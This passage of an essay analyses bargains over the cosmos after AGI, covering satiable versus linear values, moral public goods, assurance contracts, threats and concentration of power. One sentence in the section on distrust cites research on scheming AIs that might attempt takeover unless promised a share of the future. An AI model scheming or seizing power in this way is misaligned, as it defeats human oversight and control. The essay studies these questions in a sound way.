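Nardo's stratified utopia has many layers instead of two. On Earth, people live much as they do today, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Further out are societies with better institutions, longer lives, greater abundance and altered bodies, then simulated worlds and non-human minds. The outermost layer might contain matter arranged to satisfy values we wouldn't recognise, possibly with nobody to experience it. Nardo prefers dividing space to dividing time, because dividing time would eventually give Earth over to the exotic values as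 well.

Nardo gives this outcome a likelihood of about 5%, based on four estimates:

- 75% that resources go to the values that care about them most
- 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence when people divide the cosmos
- 45% that mundane values remain focused on nearby resources
- 30% that the division lasts

Nardo calls the multiplication naive. It is valid only if the four conditions are independent or if each estimate assumes that the previous conditions hold. If the conditions tend to hold together, their combined probability is higher than the product.

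One reader of the essay objected that Nardo had started from an attractive future and worked backwards to arguments for it, and said that a real war over values would probably end with one winner taking everything. Nardo accepted the criticism about method. Another reader pointed out that a value's strangeness doesn't determine how far from Earth it can be satisfied. Someone might want to be a cyborg and still want to live near the real, historic Earth, while someone else might want vast numbers of happy, recognisable descendants of humanity in distant superclusters. This reader also doubted that people who care about happy beings would give up most of the cosmos to matter that experiences nothing.

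These objections apply more to the many ordered layers than to a simple division between near and far. The layers also raise a problem of consent. Nardo wants to stop information about the outer layers from reaching the inner ones, and to offer people a move outwards when they die if they would want it on reflection. People in the inner layers couldn't agree to stay out of the outer ones, because they would know nothing about them.

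### Timing and fairness

Ruth has the most to gain if she makes a deal before anyone knows who will control the cosmos. Suppose she and Tom each have an even chance of ending up with everything. Without a deal, each has an expected score of 50%. If they agree in advance that Ruth will get the Milky Way and Tom the rest, whoever wins, each can expect almost 100%. Once the contest is over, the winner has no such reason to agree.

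In a related argument, Bostrom and colleagues say that most people would benefit from agreeing to share the gains from superintelligence before anyone knows who will build it, because they would rather have a secure moderate share than a small chance of a huge one. They also argue that people who can't bargain deserve a share. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI still bears some of the risk of its development, so fairness requires that she receive some of the benefits.

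An early bargain can also be unfair, because people who lack basic resources may sell valuable claims for very little. Suppose Ruth's people have a claim to half the distant galaxies but can't use them yet, and live on a thousandth of a star system's resources. Tom could make a stingy offer of another thousandth, or a generous one that brings them up to five star systems. The table compares Ruth's score in this bargain with her score in one made after her people have a whole star system.

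| When they bargain | No deal | Stingy offer | Generous offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her modest wants are met | 2% | 4% | 99% |
| After her modest wants are met | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Tom ends up with almost 100% whichever offer Ruth accepts. Before her wants are met, the offers differ by 95 points for her, but even the stingy one doubles her score, so she may accept it if she has no other buyer or if many sellers are competing. After her wants are met, a bad price lowers her score by only four points, and she can easily turn it down. A minimum standard of living for the sellers would therefore remove most of the unfairness before any bargaining begins.

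It is less clear whether Tom may buy cheaply from someone like Ruth, who has enough and doesn't care about the stars. She can live well without the galaxies and may know everything Tom knows, so forbidding her to sell would treat her values as a mistake. Her case differs from that of villagers who sell their wells to a trader because they don't know, as he does, that a drought is coming. They need the water to survive and lack a fact that would change their minds. The comparison fits better for people who have never heard that space settlement might be possible, or who can't picture what 20 billion galaxies means. A fair buyer would explain both before making an offer.

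Ruth might also change her mind later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will come to share Tom's view after more reflection. If she sells her half of the cosmos and then changes her mind, she loses 50 points on her new view, or five points on average. With a 90% chance that her values stay the same, the stingy offer is worth less than two points to her before her wants are met, so she should refuse it. The generous offer is worth about 87 points, so she should accept. After her wants are met, even the generous offer is worth only about 3.4 points, and she should keep the galaxies unless Tom adds something else. (This treats a point on one view as equal to a point on the other, which is debatable.)

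Giving the sellers a right to buy back their galaxies would solve much of this problem. If 10% of them changed their minds and Tom returned their galaxies, he would lose 5% of the cosmos and still have almost twice what he started with. He would have to leave enough galaxies unused to cover such returns until the sellers had finished reflecting. The same reserve could help the sellers' descendants, who may not share their indifference to the stars. The deal could also let people move between regions, if newcomers to Earth respected the way of life there.

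Even a well-informed seller may not be choosing freely if the buyer has a powerful enough AI. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Ruth's consent would then be poor evidence that the deal was good for her. She would need protections that don't depend on her ability to resist persuasion, such as an equally capable adviser or a guaranteed share that she can't sell.

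### Values that resist division

Some people want the cosmos to stay as it is. Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes have value even where nothing is alive, and that we shouldn't impose Earth's ideas of value on other worlds. They reject it for most of the cosmos because they find it obvious that a living planet is better than a dead one, but that doesn't settle how to bargain with someone who disagrees.

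The answer depends on what exactly she values. If she wants only an unspoilt night sky, protecting the Milky Way may be enough, since it contains practically every star she can see without a telescope. If she values every untouched galaxy equally, she and Tom can divide the galaxies, but each one he uses is a loss to her, so their scores add up to 100% however they divide the galaxies. If she thinks that settling any part of deep space spoils the whole, no division can satisfy them both.

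Objections to suffering also apply across boundaries. If Ruth counts bad things separately from good ones, the good in her half of the cosmos does not make up for even one star system of misery in Tom's half. Tom can therefore offer her something valuable by banning suffering in all his galaxies. If the ban makes them 1% less productive by his standards and she gives him nearly all of hers in return, he still scores about 99%. Shulman and Bostrom expect measures against extreme suffering to be an important part of any compromise, because humanity can flourish without causing it and most moral views favor preventing it. Ruth would still need a way to check that Tom was keeping his promise, and caring about distant suffering could make her easier to threaten.

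The division can also fail when people want incompatible things for Earth itself. One reader of Nardo's essay imagined a person who sees wild nature as full of suffering, and another who would find it torture to live in an environment managed by AI. Nardo replied that people who worry about suffering in nature are usually scope-sensitive, so they would care much more about preventing suffering in other galaxies than about changing Earth. They might therefore leave Earth's wilderness alone in exchange for influence elsewhere. That trade wouldn't satisfy someone who cares only about preventing suffering on Earth. Nardo has no good answer for that case, but thinks such values are rare.

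Rival claims to a sacred place are more common. Nardo's example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish temple, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both values are satiable, since one building would satisfy each, but both buildings would have to stand on the same site. Spare galaxies don't help, because neither group would accept a copy of the hill on another planet. Ord's methods for difficult trades don't help much either. Many believers would find a payment insulting. A lottery can benefit both sides only if they both want to avoid the alternative, such as a war. Otherwise, those who want to keep the mosque have no reason to risk it while it is standing.

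## Finding gains when everyone's values are linear

Tom can buy billions of galaxies from Ruth because she has no use for them. Suppose her half of the cosmos belongs to Mira instead. Tom wants as much happiness as possible, Mira wants as much freedom as possible, and each thinks the other's ideal galaxies are worthless. However they divide the cosmos, their scores add up to 100%, so Tom can gain only what Mira loses. A lottery doesn't help, because someone with a linear view is indifferent between half the galaxies for certain and an even chance at all of them.

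Tom and Mira could still trade if they disagreed about which resources are better, like the two sides in Nardo's bargain over near and far resources. But they think one galaxy is as good as another, so they can both gain only by changing what they build.

### Hybrid goods

A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores highly on two or more values. In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings that are very blissful and very wise.

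Suppose a society of happy and free people achieves a share *h* of the most value a galaxy could produce, by both Tom's and Mira's standards. If each builds only their own ideal, they both score 50%. If they build the hybrid everywhere, they both score *h*, so the deal is worthwhile if *h* is above 50%. Even a perfect hybrid can only double their scores, and they would gain less if they already saw some value in each other's galaxies. If Tom thinks Mira's societies are 30% as good as his own, he scores 65% without a deal, and a perfect hybrid would multiply his score by only about 1.5.

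Small concessions can help even if no good hybrid exists. Suppose Tom can give his people 20% of the freedom Mira wants by sacrificing 1% of their happiness, and Mira can give hers 20% of the happiness Tom wants by sacrificing 1% of their freedom. If both do so, both scores rise from 50% to 59.5%.

Someone who starts with a small share could more than double their score. If Tom owned 1% of the galaxies and Mira 99%, she would agree to a hybrid only if it achieved more than 99% of what she wants, but that hybrid could raise Tom's score almost a hundredfold. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could make a similar deal with a majority who don't, as long as treating digital minds better barely reduces what the majority achieves.

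With *N* equal parties, each starts with 1/*N* of the galaxies, so a perfect hybrid would multiply the value each party gets by *N*. But a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and Forethought's 2026 article on moral public goods expresses doubt that such a thing usually exists. The table assumes, for illustration, that each additional value a hybrid serves makes it 20% less valuable to everyone.

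| Values the hybrid serves | Share of the ideal it achieves on each | Each party's value is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 21% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 9% | 1.03 |
| 13 | 7% | 0.9 |

On this assumption, a hundred parties would do best to split into groups of four or five, with each group building its own hybrid. This would roughly double the value each party gets.

The loss could be much greater than 20%. If the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times as good as almost any other, a society that differs even slightly from that use may be worth almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a compromise is unlikely to do much better than letting everyone use their own resources if each view's best use is very specific. So whether hybrid goods help depends on the same unsettled question about fat tails as the argument for fussiness.

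### Why similar aims can leave less to trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that hybrids can be harder to find when people's values are similar, and call this a "narcissism of small differences". In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because a planet can have both temples and wilderness, but nobody can worship two rival gods in the same act.

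Tom might find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with another utilitarian for the same reason. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the environmentalist wants only to keep habitable planets wild, Tom could leave such a planet its sunlight and use the rest of its star's energy for happy minds. But a utilitarian who disagrees with Tom about which physical structures feel the most happiness would want all of the same energy for a different kind of machine.

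### How much the right view would control

If trade between linear views adds little, the value of the future depends heavily on how many resources each view controls before trading. Suppose the right view is linear and 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will then make up roughly 10 in *N* of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind.

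If one person in a thousand is an altruist, for example, altruists would be 1% of the people with linear preferences. Assuming all altruists have linear preferences, the guess implies that about a tenth of all people do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think altruists might be overrepresented because few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. But wealth and reflection could make many other people's values linear too. If everyone's became linear, the altruists' share would fall back to 1 in *N*.

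Suppose people with linear values buy nearly all the galaxies from people like Ruth and divide them equally among themselves. The altruists then control about 1% of the cosmos. If they are evenly split among ten incompatible views, those who hold the right one control 0.1%. The future would be worth only about a thousandth of the best feasible one, unless the other galaxies contained something of value.

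### A good that everyone values a little

People with different linear values may still value some of the same things. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, though none values it enough to provide it alone. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a shared good, such as civilisations of happy people, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies.

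Suppose a galaxy of copies of its owner is worth 1 to her, so a galaxy of the shared good is worth 0.001. If everyone acts alone, each person makes copies of herself and gets a value of 1. If they all switch to the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it, which are worth 1,000 to each person.

More generally, suppose people value the private good *k* times as much as the shared one, and *n* people switch together. Each gives up 1 and gains *n*/*k*, so the agreement benefits them only if *n* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 1,000, an agreement between 500 people would halve each participant's value, while one between 2,000 would double it.

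The gain keeps growing as more people join because they need only one good that they already share, not a design that combines a million different ideals. This works only when their values partly overlap, since people with nothing in common couldn't reach such an agreement and people who agreed completely wouldn't need one.

Forethought also extends the earlier example of people who each divide $10,000 between basic needs and copies. There are now ten billion of them, with $100 trillion in total, and each gets 5 × 10⁻¹² units of utility from every dollar that anyone spends on the shared good. Each person still gets 0.025 units from a dollar she spends on copies, which is five billion times what she gets from a dollar spent on the shared good.

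| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Under the agreement, whenever one person gives a dollar to the shared good, so does everyone else. Her dollar therefore leads to ten billion dollars of spending on it, which adds 0.05 units of utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. She also cuts her spending on basic needs from $400 to $100. With only four billion people, the same dollar would add 0.02 units, and everyone would keep spending on copies.

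Nobody knows what the ratio would be. Forethought considers a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible, and takes this as a reason to distribute power widely. If the ratio is a million, a thousand rulers dividing the cosmos among themselves would have no reason to fund the shared good, but ten million owners would.

The altruists' small share of the galaxies would then matter much less. If they control 1% but everyone else values the same good even slightly, an agreement could devote almost all the galaxies to that good. The outcome would depend less on how selfish people are than on which values they share.

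### From poor relief to distant galaxies

The idea began as an argument about poverty. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) observed that he benefits when poverty is relieved, whoever pays for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. Hochman and Rodgers (1969) developed the point into an economic theory in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of that theory, they treated income transfers as a public good, which let them argue for redistribution on grounds of efficiency.

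The term "moral public good" comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020), which describes an imaginary kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about that peasant than about himself, so giving the dollar away is worth one cent to him. If a tax transfers a dollar from every noble to the peasants, however, each noble gets a thousand times that benefit, or $10, for the same dollar.

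On these assumptions, the nobles' ideal tax would take about 45% of their income and leave the two classes with equal total incomes. Christiano says they would prefer a 90% tax, but that rate would leave them about as satisfied as they would be with no tax.

A reader objected that generosity varies, so the most generous quarter of the population might fund such a good themselves whenever the average person supports it. One reply was that a noble would have to care about peasants a thousand times more to give voluntarily than to support the tax, and more than a million times more in a country the size of the United States. Generosity might not vary that much. People like Tom would fund happy civilisations without any agreement, but only in the galaxies they own.

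### Free-riding and voluntary contracts

In the example with a million galaxies, someone who makes copies while everyone else funds the shared good gets 1 from her copies and 999.999 from the others' galaxies. Her total is 1,000.999, more than the 1,000 she would get by contributing. Each person does better by making copies, whatever the others do, but if they all make copies, each ends up with 1. Owners can't solve this problem by charging for access, because people who value the good for moral reasons benefit from its existence without visiting it.

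Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. Requiring everyone to sign prevents free-riding, but it also lets a single refusal or mistake stop the project. Even if each of a million people were 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that they all would is only about one in 22,000.

Forethought therefore considers a contract that takes effect if 90% of people sign. A person's signature matters only if the others are exactly one signature short. If they already have enough, her contribution is wasted under the model's assumptions. Suppose a thousand people value the shared good at 1% of the private one, and each signatory would pay $1. With exactly 900 signatures, everyone would get a benefit worth $9, so someone whose signature is decisive gains $8 after paying her $1, while someone whose signature is unnecessary loses $1 by signing. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates,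 each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds 33% of the time.

Larger populations don't always solve the problem. If 100 million people value the shared good at 0.1% of the private one, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, a successful contract would still give each signatory a benefit worth $900 for $1, but the contract almost always fails. Forethought puts its chance of success at 0.001%, although solving their equation gives about 0.1%. The number of signatures typically varies by thousands in a population this large, so one signature is very unlikely to be decisive.

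Other voluntary methods have similar weaknesses. Paying signers a small sum if the contract fails makes signing a little more attractive, but people can still hope that it succeeds without them. Quadratic funding needs outside money to match people's donations. Forethought also cites Saijo and Yamato's (2010) proof that, for some classes of one-shot mechanism, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded. Mechanisms with several rounds, in which people can see who has already paid, might work better, but Forethought has studied them less.

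Advanced technology may create new ways to cheat. Someone who expects an offer could alter her mind so that she no longer cares about the shared good. She would then refuse to contribute, the organisers would leave her out, and the others would fund what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to fund it. The organisers could announce that the deal requires a contribution from everyone who has ever valued the good. But people would then have a reason to alter their values before the announcement, so the organisers would want to announce as early as possible.

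### Taxation and its costs

Social pressure can make people contribute in a small community, but Friedman thought this was much harder in a large, impersonal one. He therefore accepted, with regret, that the government should use taxes to relieve poverty. Forethought similarly considers taxation by one or a few governments the best current approach for the galaxies.

Taxing everyone for a shared good hurts the people who don't value it. Suppose 600,000 of the million galaxy owners value the shared good and vote to devote every galaxy to it. Each supporter's value rises from 1 to 1,000, while the other 400,000 lose everything. If the supporters taxed only themselves, they would still get 600 each, and the others would keep their galaxies. But exempting people who don't value the good gives everyone a reason to claim that they don't. Christiano would be happy to exempt the purely selfish from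 paying for redistribution, but notes that the government can't just ask people whether they want to pay more tax.

Friedman feared that a majority would stop taxing itself to help others and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no remedy except the voters' self-restraint. He also believed that government welfare programmes had reduced private charity. If the same happened with galaxies, people like Tom might make smaller voluntary contributions once a government had taken over the task.

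### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a proposal for removing free-riding without a government. Suppose two copies of one program play a game where each does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. Neither copy can affect the other, but they run the same code, so if one cooperates, the other almost certainly does too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this reasoning to people and to similar decision-makers too far away for any contact. If a galaxy owner funds the shared good, that is evidence that distant people like her do the same. If she makes copies of herself instead, that is evidence that they also choose their private goods, so she can't expect to free-ride on them. On Forethought's account, she should fund the shared good if similar decision-makers who value it outnumber those who share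 her private values by more than the ratio *k*, counting each in proportion to how closely their choice matches hers. This would give even a dictator who owned every reachable galaxy a reason to contribute. The argument requires a universe large enough to contain many such decision-makers, and enough similarity for one choice to be evidence about another. It also requires people to care about what happens in places they can never affect, and to accept a decision theory that counts evidence about choices they don't cause. Someone who thinks that only the effects of her own choice matter will still free-ride. Treutlein adds that the gains shrink as people become less confident that others with different values exist, and that a subgroup may sometimes do better by abandoning the common compromise.

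### Preferences that weaken the effect

Even a perfect agreement might not change what people buy. Someone with fixed-share preferences who spends 6% of her wealth on shared goods will still spend 6% when each dollar she gives brings in ten billion more.

If people have diminishing returns instead, spreading wealth more widely can reduce funding for the shared good unless they can also cooperate. Suppose each person's utility is √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is her spending on private goods and *g* is everyone's total spending on the shared good. Applying Forethought's general formulas to this case gives these results.

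| Who owns the resources | Share spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One person | 1% |
| A million people without an agreement | one part in 100 million |
| A million people with an agreement | 99.99% |

A single owner gets so much of the private good that an extra unit adds little, so he spends more on the shared good. If there are a million separate owners, each has far less and spends almost everything on the private good.

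The single owner can do better even than people who cooperate. Suppose each person wants exactly one galaxy for private use, and values it more than a million galaxies devoted to the shared good. A million people with a million galaxies would then leave nothing for the shared good, while a single owner would leave 999,999.

### When the shared good is not worth having

Tom also has to ask what people would fund together. Suppose he thinks a galaxy filled with blissful copies of one person is 10% as good as his ideal. If all the owners make copies, the future scores 10%. If they agree to fund happy human civilisations, which he considers 30% as good, it scores 30%. But it scores zero if they agree to keep the galaxies as nature reserves, and it could be worse than extinction if they build prisons to punish wrongdoers excessively.

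Forethought gives reserves and punishment as examples of shared goods that could be worse than private consumption. They don't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. This makes the prisons somewhat less worrying, but it doesn't show that the shared good would be close to Tom's ideal. Forethought also worries that an agreement between humans would favour human-like minds, even if other minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources.

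If some uses of resources are objectively best, many people may give them at least a little weight, so those uses could be a good that everyone agrees to promote together. But people might prefer an agreement with a smaller group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values her nation's good at 0.01 and a universal good at 0.0001, on a scale where her own copies are worth 1. If a billion fellow nationalists cooperate, each unit she contributes is worth ten million to her. If all ten billion people cooperate on the universal good, each unit is worth one million. She would prefer the wider agreement only if she valued the universal good more than a tenth as much as the national one.

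## Protecting a compromise against threats and seizures of power

The bargains described so far work only if the parties keep to them. Someone with enough power might prefer to seize the galaxies, and a ruthless party might try to get them through threats.

### Sharing or fighting

Suppose Ruth and Tom can each have half of everything reachable for certain, or they can fight over it. Fighting destroys 10% of the resources, and each has a 50% chance of winning all the rest. For Tom, sharing is worth 0.50 and fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, so he slightly prefers to share. For Ruth, sharing is worth almost 1 and fighting only about 0.5, because half the cosmos already gives her nearly everything she wants.

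More generally, let *p* be a party's chance of winning, *s* the fraction of resources that survives the fight, and *x* the share on offer. A linear party does better by fighting if *p* × *s* is greater than *x*. The table shows the smallest share each party should accept if a fight destroys 10% of the resources, using *r*/(*r* + 0.05) for Ruth.

| Chance of winning | Tom's minimum | Ruth's minimum |
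|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% of everything | a twentieth of a star system |
| 80% | 72% of everything | a fifth of a star system |
| 99% | 89% of everything | five star systems |

Ruth should settle for five star systems even if she is 99% sure she would win. The smallest share Tom would accept rises in proportion to his chances of winning, so a linear party that expects to win is the hardest to hold to any bargain. If Tom expected to win and could do so without destroying anything, he would want nearly the whole cosmos.

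Two linear parties can still find a deal if they agree on each side's chance of winning. Tom needs at least *ps* and his rival Mira needs at least (1 − *p*)*s*, which adds up to *s*, so they can divide the part that fighting would have destroyed. But if fighting would destroy 10% of the total and each believes they have a 60% chance of winning, each demands at least 54%, and no division can give both that much. With that 10% loss, talks fail whenever their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 111%.

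Distrust also increases the share Tom would need. If he thinks there is only an 80% chance that Mira will honour the deal, and expects nothing if she doesn't, his minimum at even odds rises from 45% to 56%. If he has an 80% chance of winning and thinks there is only a 70% chance that she will honour the deal, he would need 103% of the cosmos, so no offer is large enough. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* raises the same problem for powerful AIs with scope-sensitive preferences, which might ignore an offer and try to take over unless people promised them a substantial share of the future, plus extra for the risk that people would break the promise.

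The parties' odds of winning a war can also shift after they sign. Tom would keep to an equal split only while his chance of winning is below 56%. Ruth is safer if she has the Milky Way and Tom has everything else. Even if he were certain to win, he would not start a war that destroyed 10% of the cosmos to gain one more galaxy. He might still seize the Milky Way if doing so used up less than a galaxy's worth of resources, so Ruth needs defences that would make an attack use up more than that.

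### Compromise as an alternative to winner-takes-all

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies similar reasoning to groups competing to build the first superintelligent AI. In its main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if this eliminates most habitats. If each side has a 50% chance of imposing its values and scores 100 for winning and 0 for losing, each expects 50. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and species diversity. The welfarists could then remove much of the insect suffering while keeping some of every species, and both sides might score about 60.

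Both sides gain because each can satisfy its most important concerns first. They don't have to be equally strong. In a version where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the Nash solution gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that such bargains reward power, however unfair that seems. He also cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement close to their odds of winning.

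Tom and Mira have less reason to compromise because neither values the other's galaxies. Unless they can trade different kinds of resources or build something they both value, their only reason to share is to avoid the damage from fighting. A technology that made takeovers quick and bloodless would remove that reason. Someone whose value rises with the square of resources would fight even at the original 10% loss, because an even chance of winning the remaining 90% is worth 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, while a guaranteed half is worth only 0.5², or 0.25.

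The parties to a compromise also need a way to check and enforce it, which distance makes difficult. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light years across. The most distant delegates would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take just as long to get back. A galaxy that broke the agreement could destroy the inspectors, and the other galaxies might never be able to prove it.

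He therefore thinks the easiest time to agree is before the first probes leave. Each faction could take its own region, or they could send the same mixture of factions everywhere. With a mixture, nobody gains by settling more than their share, and each faction can watch the others locally. This suits Tom and Mira better than Ruth, who wants a secure home and has no use for a small presence in every galaxy. The factions would also have to police one another indefinitely.

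The parties may also want different things later. Tomasik doubts that minds can keep their goals unchanged over billions of years while they keep learning. Wealth could change behaviour much sooner, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the outcome therefore depends on when people bargain. Someone who bargains like Ruth when the agreement is signed could bargain like Tom a few decades later.

### How a threat differs from trade

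In an ordinary trade, either side can walk away and be no worse off than if the other had never existed. Someone making a threat deliberately worsens the other side's disagreement point. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

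The wording of a deal doesn't always show whether it is a trade or a threat. Suppose Ruth gives Tom some of her galaxies in return for his promise not to run dangerous experiments near her home. This is a trade if he wanted the results and would have run the experiments anyway, but a threat if he planned them only to get her galaxies. To tell the difference, a court would have to know what he would have done if she had nothing to give.

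Threats can do people great harm even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and could therefore lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Superintelligent AI could let people bind themselves to keep promises, which would remove much of the distrust that prevents trade today. But in Forethought's summary of their essay, MacAskill notes that groups could also bind themselves, or alter their own minds, to carry out threats.

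### Which views lose most if people carry out threats

Suppose people carry out threats by using 1% of all resources to create the worst things they can, and the other 99% goes to the best possible use. The table compares how several views value this future, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1.

| View | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| Linear, good and bad weighed equally | 0.98 |
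| Linear, bad things count 100 times as much | −0.01 |
| Ruth's curve, bad subtracted from good first | almost 1 |
| Ruth's curve, bad counted separately, with a floor | almost 0 |
| Ruth's curve, bad counted separately, without a floor | −2 × 10¹⁹ |

The first two rows follow Moorhouse and MacAskill's example. Tom loses two percentage points, one because the resources don't go to good use and one because of the harm. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good things, the harm outweighs everything good done with the other 99% of resources.

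Ruth wants no more than a few star systems for herself, but this protects her only if she subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, and doesn't give the bad much extra weight. Otherwise she can lose nearly everything or end up with an outcome she considers far worse than extinction. If she counts bad things separately, even one star system of misery is a disaster for her, so she needs people not to carry out threats at all, and limiting their size wouldn't help her much.

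Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a mostly-great future is unlikely on most of the views they consider if executed threats use even a small but meaningful share of resources. If people could prevent such threats, a mostly-great future would be unlikely only on linear views, because trade between people who hold those views adds so little.

To see how much prevention could be worth, suppose there is a 10% chance that executed threats will take up 1% of resources. Tom expects to lose only 0.2 points, so he should give up at most 0.2% of the cosmos to remove the risk. Someone who counts bad things a hundred times as much should give up about 10%. If Ruth counts bad things separately with a floor, she expects a score of about 90% with half the cosmos and the risk, but 95% with a single star system and no risk. She should therefore be willing to give up almost everything she owns to remove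 the risk, but unfortunately a threatener could demand just as much.

The 10% and the 1% are only illustrations, and there is very little published work for estimating the true figures. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they have not looked deeply into threats, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about it can sometimes make threats more likely. MacAskill's best guess is that a surviving future would be worth 5–10% of the best feasible one on average. But when he argues that compromise raises this value comfortably above 1%, he sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale and calls this "a big caveat".

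### Laws and surrogate goals

Most legal systems already forbid some threats, especially threats of violence, and may refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. But it is hard to draw the line between threats and lawful requests. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that it would be stable. Groups that expect to profit from threats have a reason to oppose it. Enforcement would also require someone who can inspect and overrule every owner of a galaxy, which would give that person a great deal of power.

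Another proposal is for potential victims to adopt a surrogate goal, something harmless that they deliberately come to care about so that threats will target it instead of what they originally valued. Ruth might come to dislike blue spheres as much as she dislikes suffering. Someone could then demand her galaxies by threatening to make blue spheres. Nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat, but she might still have to give up her galaxies to prevent it.

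The surrogate has to be about as attractive a target as the original. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models why this is difficult when the threatener knows things that the victim doesn't, such as how badly third parties would react. If they would punish cruelty but only laugh at blue spheres, Ruth's new goal could make threats less risky and therefore more frequent. If making the spheres would be harder for the threatener than causing suffering, he would go on threatening to cause suffering. Ruth has to choose her surrogate without knowing which of these is true.

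### When too few people hold power

Moorhouse and MacAskill's hopes for compromise depend on the best values having at least some supporters among those in power. If one person in a thousand holds a view and ten people chosen at random rule the world, there is a 99% chance that none of them holds it. With a thousand rulers the chance is 37%, and with ten thousand it is less than 0.01%. If only one person in a million holds the view, it would take about three million rulers to have a 95% chance of including a supporter. Real rulers are not a random sample, so views that are rare among ambitious people are even less likely to be represented.

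A seizure of power by a small group endangers rare linear values more than it endangers Ruth's. The rulers could satisfy everyone with values like hers using a tiny share of what they own, but she would have no way to make them do it. Such a small group would also be less likely to fund the goods that everybody values slightly.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power, because human labour soon becomes worthless and those who can spend the most on computing power have access to the greatest cognitive abilities. Some readers of Moorhouse and MacAskill's drafts were not very worried about this, because they expected even a dictator with good advisers to discover and pursue what is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that unlikely, since people may not want such advice or may not act on it.

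Their pessimism does not necessarily give everyone a reason to seek power, according to Forethought's web version of the essay. If nobody else will come to share your values, the future will be good by your standards only to the extent that you control it. But suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you held all of it. Increasing your power a hundredfold would add only about a millionth of that value. If people's values do tend to converge, you could probably do more good by slightly raising the chance that humanity survives or slightly improving the future if it does.

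That argument works for ordinary people, but much less well for the few who might seize control. Someone with a 1% chance of ruling everything could gain about ten thousand times as much as the person in the example. Moorhouse and MacAskill make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power, but such people are also the hardest to hold to a bargain.

One proposed safeguard is for rival powers to strike a bargain before they know which of them will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the powers enforce such a bargain through repeated rounds of growth, AI systems that let each side bind itself, and third parties.

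The drawback is that people may commit themselves to enormous consequences before they understand them, when they could no longer work to earn back what they lose. A summary of the article *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, and capping the fraction of future resources they can stake. Even a 1% cap would allow Ruth to be insured, because 1% of everything reachable is 200 million galaxies. But if she could sell only 1% of her half to Tom, his share would rise from 50% to just 50.5%, whereas an unrestricted sale could give him nearly everything.

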